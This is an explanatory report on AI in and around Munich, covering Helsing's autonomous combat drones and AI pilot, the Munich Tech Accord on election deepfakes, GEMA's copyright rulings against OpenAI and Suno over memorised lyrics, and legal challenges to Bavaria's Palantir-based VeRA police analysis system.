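Helsing also develops an AI pilot called Centaur. In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur control a Gripen E fighter on three test flights, with a human pilot in the cockpit who could take back control. The software manoeuvred against an opponent too far away to see and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight the opponent was a real aircraft. The public account of these flights also comes from the companies involved, Saab and Helsing, and Saab is an investor in Helsing.

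Centaur is meant to fly the CA-1 Europa, an unmanned combat jet that Helsing is developing with Grob Aircraft, a Bavarian manufacturer it bought in 2025. The jet is 11 metres long and has a maximum take-off weight of four tonnes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Defense technology startup Helsing raises $1.8B at $18B valuation* (2026). Its planned missions include long-range strikes and electronic warfare, alone or in a swarm. Helsing aims to fly it for the first time in early 2027 and bring it into service around 2029.

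The German government is also buying software for unmanned aircraft. In June 2026 it was preparing a €580 million contract with Helsing for a "combat cloud", which shares data between aircraft (Stan, 2026, *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract*). The plan rescued part of FCAS, a failed European fighter project. In November Helsing gave the procurement office the source code for the first version of the project's mission software, which the state owns (Großwald, 2026, *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code*). State engineers can now inspect that code, but to check any part that relies on a trained network they would also need the weights and a good set of tests.

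### The argument over targeting software

Scherf argues that NATO urgently needs such weapons to protect its eastern border. When Helsing presented the HX-2, Scherf said it offered autonomy "while retaining full human control and oversight" (Helsing, 2024). Ek argues more broadly that Europe needs its own advanced technology to defend itself without depending on others. The war in Ukraine has persuaded many former sceptics. Social Democrats in the Bundestag were long wary of arming drones, but Andreas Schwarz, their spokesman on the defence budget, told Defense News that Germany had to adapt to "the realities that exist in the world".

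Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University Munich, is one of Germany's best-known critics of delegating attack decisions to machines. In the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's *There's a danger that things operating at machine speed can spin out*, he warns that such systems could escape human control because they act so fast. Sauer does not reject military AI, and writes that nobody in Germany disputes that the armed forces should take advantage of autonomy in weapons. In his essay for the foundation, he complains that Germany, unlike several of its allies, had no official position on such autonomy. This made it harder to agree on standards, certify new systems and answer reasonable public concerns.

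Helsing answers critics like Sauer by saying that an operator confirms each target. That is a good answer for a single drone with a clear picture, but it becomes weaker as the number of drones grows. Helsing advertises swarms of HX-2s under a single operator. If ten drones each find a target within the same minute, the operator has six seconds for each and may approve whatever the software proposes. If the software mistakes a wrecked tank for a working one, the strike only wastes a drone, but the same haste could kill people in a misidentified vehicle. Limits on how many drones one person may supervise, and a minimum time for each decision, may therefore matter more than the general promise of human control.

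### Other drone makers

Quantum Systems, based in Gilching, just west of Munich, is the second-largest of the new companies. It makes reconnaissance drones such as the Vector, which took part in a German army exercise with AI-controlled swarms. The company raised over $1 billion about two weeks before Helsing's July 2026 round, and *Investoren pumpen 1,8 Milliarden US-Dollar in Helsing* (aero.de, 2026) puts its value at nearly that of Lufthansa, or somewhere below €11 billion. Smaller firms nearby include ARX Robotics, which builds unmanned ground vehicles, and Tytan Technologies, which makes drones that intercept other drones. Großwald argues that a lack of money no longer holds these companies back, because investors now fund them long before armies place orders or receive working equipment.

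### The Munich Security Conference and the Tech Accord

Every February the Munich Security Conference brings heads of government, ministers, generals and company executives to the city. The event is private and passes no resolutions, but participants often announce agreements there. On 16 February 2024, twenty technology companies presented the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, TikTok and X, and their number later rose to 27. Midjourney, which ran one of the most popular image generators, did not sign.

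The accord covered realistic AI-generated audio, video and images that fake what candidates or election officials say or do, or that mislead voters about when and how to vote. A month earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the primary. The companies made eight commitments: to develop tools such as watermarks and labels of origin, assess their models for risks, try to detect deceptive content on their platforms, respond to it appropriately, share what they learned, inform the public about their policies, work with outside experts and support media literacy.

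The accord did not require the companies to ban or remove such content. Each company decided what response was appropriate. The accord had no deadlines, common measurements, outside auditor or penalties, and it did not cover AI-written text.

This made compliance hard to judge. Mark Warner, chairman of the US Senate's intelligence committee, asked the signatories for details in May 2024. He published their answers that August and was disappointed, particularly because few companies had given victims of impersonation a clear way to report it. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, reviewed the pledge in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It credited companies with some progress but criticised the lack of any way to hold them to their promises.

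Deceptive AI did less damage in 2024 than many feared. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no deceptive intent in half of their cases, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. These findings don't show that the accord worked, because nobody knows how much deceptive content there would have been without it, and researchers can't easily count fakes shared in private messages.

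Neither the 2025 conference nor the 2026 one produced a similar pledge on military AI. Disputes between Europe and the United States dominated both. In 2025 US Vice President JD Vance attacked European governments for restricting speech online, and criticised Romania for annulling a presidential election over suspected Russian interference on social media. Defence companies could also reach customers at the conference, and Helsing announced its 6,000 HX-2s for Ukraine the day before the 2025 one opened. Governments negotiated over limits on military AI at a separate summit in A Coruña, Spain, about a week before the 2026 conference. Of the 85 countries present, 35, including Germany, signed a non-binding declaration on its responsible use, but the United States and China did not.

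## Court cases over songs in AI models and police data analysis

The Munich Regional Court has ruled against two AI companies in cases brought by GEMA, the German collecting society that licenses songs and collects fees for composers, lyricists and publishers. On 11 November 2025, GEMA won most of its case against OpenAI over song lyrics in ChatGPT. On 31 July 2026, it won against Suno, an American company whose software generates music. The court threatened both companies with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation of its orders. The same chamber decided both cases, so the second ruling does not independently confirm the first.

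### GEMA v. OpenAI

The case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach and "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer, and two models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained both models on the lyrics. According to the judges in LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT, without web search, for the text, the refrain or a verse of each song by title. ChatGPT returned large parts of five songs. For the other four, it got at least a refrain or part of a verse right and made up other lines.

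OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked these answers. The lawyers had tried their prompts several times, and had set up some versions of the chatbot as "experts" that knew all lyrics. To show how far a user can steer the output, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a puzzle of 13 small tasks, whose answers together made up lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The court thought the puzzle supported GEMA, because OpenAI had needed 13 leading tasks to obtain a few lines, while GEMA had only needed to name the song.

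The court also ruled out chance, because the lyrics were too long and complex, but it gave no calculation. The shortest passage it examined closely was the opening of "Männer", which has 15 words. Suppose that a model that had never seen the song had a 1 in 20 chance of choosing each correct word. The chance of getting all 15 in a row would be

(1/20)¹⁵ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁰

The passage would therefore appear about 3 times in 10²⁰ attempts. Real lyrics are often easier to guess, as in this passage, where all four lines start with the same word. But even with a 1 in 2 chance for each word, the passage would appear once in about 33,000 attempts, and the 25-word refrain of "36 Grad" once in about 34 million. Coincidence is a poor explanation for nine songs, so training must have left the wording of these passages in the model's weights in some form.

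### Memorisation as copying

The court then had to decide whether weights that can produce a text are legally a copy of it. German courts treat any physical fixation of a work as a copy if it lets people perceive the work, directly or with technical help. The court considered both conditions met because the weights are stored on servers and can be turned into readable lyrics with a chatbot and a screen.

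OpenAI replied that nobody could point to a part of the model that contained the lyrics. It said the weights reflected patterns from all the training data, and the probability of a particular sequence of words arose only when the model processed a prompt. The court responded by comparing the model to MP3 files, which count as copies of a song even though compression discards some of the sound, and to JPEG files, some of which scatter the information about a picture throughout the file. The court therefore did not need to settle how memorisation works in detail. The model's ability to generate the lyrics in recognisable form was enough.

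The comparisons are only partly convincing. An MP3 file can only reproduce one recording, and it sounds the same each time, while the same weights can answer questions on thousands of subjects and may word the answer differently each time. The low odds of a coincidence show that the lyrics shaped the weights, but not whether being able to reproduce a text amounts to storing a copy. A pianist who knows a sonata by heart can reproduce it too, and no court would call the pianist's memory a copy. However, a company can duplicate and sell a file of weights, which nobody can do with a pianist's memory.

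Lemley and Cooper (2026) write in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that copyright law has never had to decide this question. They expect American courts to find a copy of a work in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract. GEMA's lyrics would probably pass that test. The Munich court went further and said that a copy can exist even if extracting it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the weights.

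A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite result in Getty Images v. Stability AI, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Judge Joanna Smith held that the model was not an "infringing copy" under English law, because its weights neither stored nor reproduced Getty's photographs. *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in the British journalists' union magazine The Freelance, treats the two rulings as directly contradictory. The results conflict, but the evidence differed. Getty did not argue that the weights stored its photographs, only that a model could be an infringing copy if its makers had copied protected works during training. Smith therefore did not have to decide the legal position when a model answers a simple question with a protected text almost word for word. She later gave Getty permission to appeal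 on the "infringing copy" issue.

### The text and data mining exception

OpenAI's main defence was the text and data mining exception in EU and German law, which allows copying works to analyse them automatically unless the rightsholder has opted out. The company argued that EU lawmakers knew about AI training and wanted to permit it, so the exception had to cover any copies that training left in a model.

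The court agreed that the exception applies to AI training in principle, but it distinguished between building the dataset and training the model. Developers may copy works into a dataset, because these copies only prepare the analysis and do not affect what authors can earn. But lyrics memorised by the model serve no further analysis, and they let a chatbot give the public the work itself. OpenAI had also called memorisation a "rare bug", which made it harder to argue that it had made the copies for analysis.

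This reasoning could affect far more than nine songs. According to LG München I, the exception does not cover training on protected works if developers cannot prevent memorisation. Developers would then need licences. OpenAI had told the court that it could not entirely rule out such outputs, and that current methods could not make a finished model unlearn a particular text. OpenAI also accused GEMA of suing only to force a licensing model on it, but the court found that a collecting society may also want to stop unlicensed use.

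Finally, OpenAI argued that the user makes the copy by typing the prompt. The court held OpenAI responsible because it had chosen the training data and designed the model, and GEMA's questions had not supplied the lyrics. Responsibility could shift to a user who provokes an output, as in OpenAI's own puzzle.

### The order against OpenAI

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI must also tell GEMA how much it used the lyrics and what it earned, and pay damages, though the court has not set an amount. OpenAI asked for at least six months to comply and warned that a ban might force it to withdraw from Germany. The judges refused. GEMA had sent its formal warning a year earlier, and by OpenAI's account, the company could have trained a new model in six months.

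GEMA lost one claim. It wanted to stop ChatGPT from attributing garbled versions of songs to their lyricists, arguing that this violated the lyricists' personality rights. In two cases, ChatGPT had named the band instead of the lyricists. In the others, the court found that the error affected only the lyricists' professional lives, and not severely. The lyricists also had little need for this claim because OpenAI was no longer allowed to show the altered lyrics. GEMA has to pay 20 per cent of the costs.

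The case is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court. In the meantime, GEMA can enforce each of the two bans if it provides €200,000 as security. OpenAI expected the appeal hearing about 18 months after the first ruling, which would be spring 2027.

### GEMA v. Suno

The Suno case concerned six musical works, including "Forever Young", "Rasputin" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". Suno trained its models in the United States on millions of recordings. It copied these six works from YouTube and bypassed a technical barrier that hides the address of each audio file, according to LG München I (2026).

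The evidence was less direct than in the OpenAI case. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered 338 prompts with the original lyrics, the title and a style such as "Disco, late 70s", but no melody. Suno generates two recordings for each prompt, so GEMA had about 676 recordings, from which it picked the clearest match for each work. Suno argued that the syllables and stresses of the lyrics largely determine the rhythm and the shape of the melody.

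GEMA used 176 prompts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" but only four for "Mambo No. 5". A close match among the eight recordings for "Mambo No. 5" is much stronger evidence than one among the 352 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". GEMA maintained that its other attempts had also produced infringing music, in which case the selection would matter less. Suno also argued that its weights had too little space for even 1 per cent of the training data. But 1 per cent of several million recordings is tens of thousands of songs, so even a small fraction of that would leave room for six hits. Hits are also likely candidates for memorisation, because researchers suspect that models mainly memorise what appears many times in the training data.

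According to The Freelance, the court found four infringements: copying the works for training in the United States, memorising them in a model on servers in Germany, offering this model to the public, and generating the outputs. Only the claim over American training was entirely new. Suno argued that a German court had no jurisdiction over that claim. The judges relied on the German law on collecting societies, which GEMA interprets as allowing it to bring all its claims against an infringer before one court. In its London case, Getty had dropped its claim over training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain.

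Because Suno had copied the works in the United States, the court applied American law, including fair use, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Suno relied on two June 2025 rulings, Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta, in which federal judges in California had treated training on books as highly "transformative" and ruled for the AI companies on that point. The Munich court rejected the defence after a 30-page discussion.

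The facts of the American cases were more favourable to the AI companies. The authors who sued Anthropic did not claim that its chatbot had given users copies of their books. In the Meta case, tests could not extract more than 50 words from any of the books, and the authors offered little evidence of lost sales. GEMA, by contrast, had recordings that resembled the songs and argued that such music competes directly with them. The judge in the Anthropic case allowed the company's scanning of books it had bought but refused to excuse its downloading of pirated books for a permanent library. Suno's copying from YouTube is closer to the downloading than to the scanning.

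The order forbids Suno to copy the six works for training in the United States, to store them in a model in Germany and to offer them there. Suno also owes damages for four of the works and must pay all the costs. GEMA can enforce the bans provisionally if it provides €150,000 in security for each, and any appeal would go to the court that has the OpenAI case. The ban on copying for training in the United States may be hard to enforce, since American courts are not bound by a German view of fair use. The bans on storing and offering the works in Germany may put more pressure on Suno, because it needs servers near its German users to deliver music quickly.

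### Like Company v. Google

The EU's Court of Justice could settle part of this dispute for all member states. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google for allegedly using its news articles to train the chatbot Gemini and to answer users' questions. A court in Budapest referred four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who proposes a ruling to the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026.

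Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the two questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He added that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. But developers need lawful access to those works, which excludes pirate sites (Cornelißen, *EuGH-Gutachten*, 2026). Suno would probably fail this condition.

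The opinion is of limited help to OpenAI because the Munich court also accepted that the exception applies to training in principle, and objected only to the copies that remain in the model. A general statement that training is allowed does not necessarily cover those copies. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional.

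On chatbot answers, Szpunar was closer to the Munich judges. In his view, a chatbot that fetches an article from the web may report the facts in it, but it can infringe the publisher's rights if it gets past a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such use is part of its business model or if it has not taken credible measures to prevent it.

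The opinion does not bind the judges, who are still deliberating, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. If they follow Szpunar, they will leave the training questions for a later case. GEMA had asked the Munich court to refer its own questions to Luxembourg. The court declined, partly because it was confident that the EU judges would deal with the central problem of AI training in Like Company. That confidence now looks optimistic, and the Munich Higher Regional Court may have to refer the questions itself.

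### VeRA

Bavaria's police face a legal challenge over VeRA, an analysis system that runs on software from the American company Palantir. VeRA searches across separate police databases, such as case files and wanted lists, and shows connections between people, addresses, phone numbers and vehicles. The state's criminal police office signed the contract in March 2022. The Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology then examined the source code for the state and found no hidden access for outsiders. This addressed a technical concern about Palantir, but not the legal question of whether the police may link the data in this way.

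The Federal Constitutional Court set the standard in February 2023, when it ruled on similar police powers in Hesse and Hamburg. It held that linking existing records is a new intrusion into people's privacy, because it can reveal things that no single record shows. The more data the police may include and the more powerful the analysis, the stricter the conditions must be. The police may use far-reaching analysis only if there is a sufficiently specific danger to an especially important interest, such as someone's life or freedom.

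Bavaria created a legal basis for VeRA in 2024 with Article 61a of its Police Tasks Act. In July 2025 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties organisation, filed a constitutional complaint against the article. The group argues that it permits analysis too early, before a specific danger exists, and that searches can include victims, witnesses and other people who have done nothing wrong. The group also says there is too little protection against software errors and discrimination.

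The state argues that VeRA collects no new data and searches only records the police already hold lawfully, on their own computers. This answers fears of a data leak well, but it is a weak response to the complaint because the 2023 ruling treats the linking itself as the intrusion. The state would have a stronger defence if it showed that Article 61a limits the data and the occasions for a search tightly enough. A constitutional complaint does not suspend a law, so the police can keep using VeRA unless the court stops them. The challenge to Hesse's law took more than three years.
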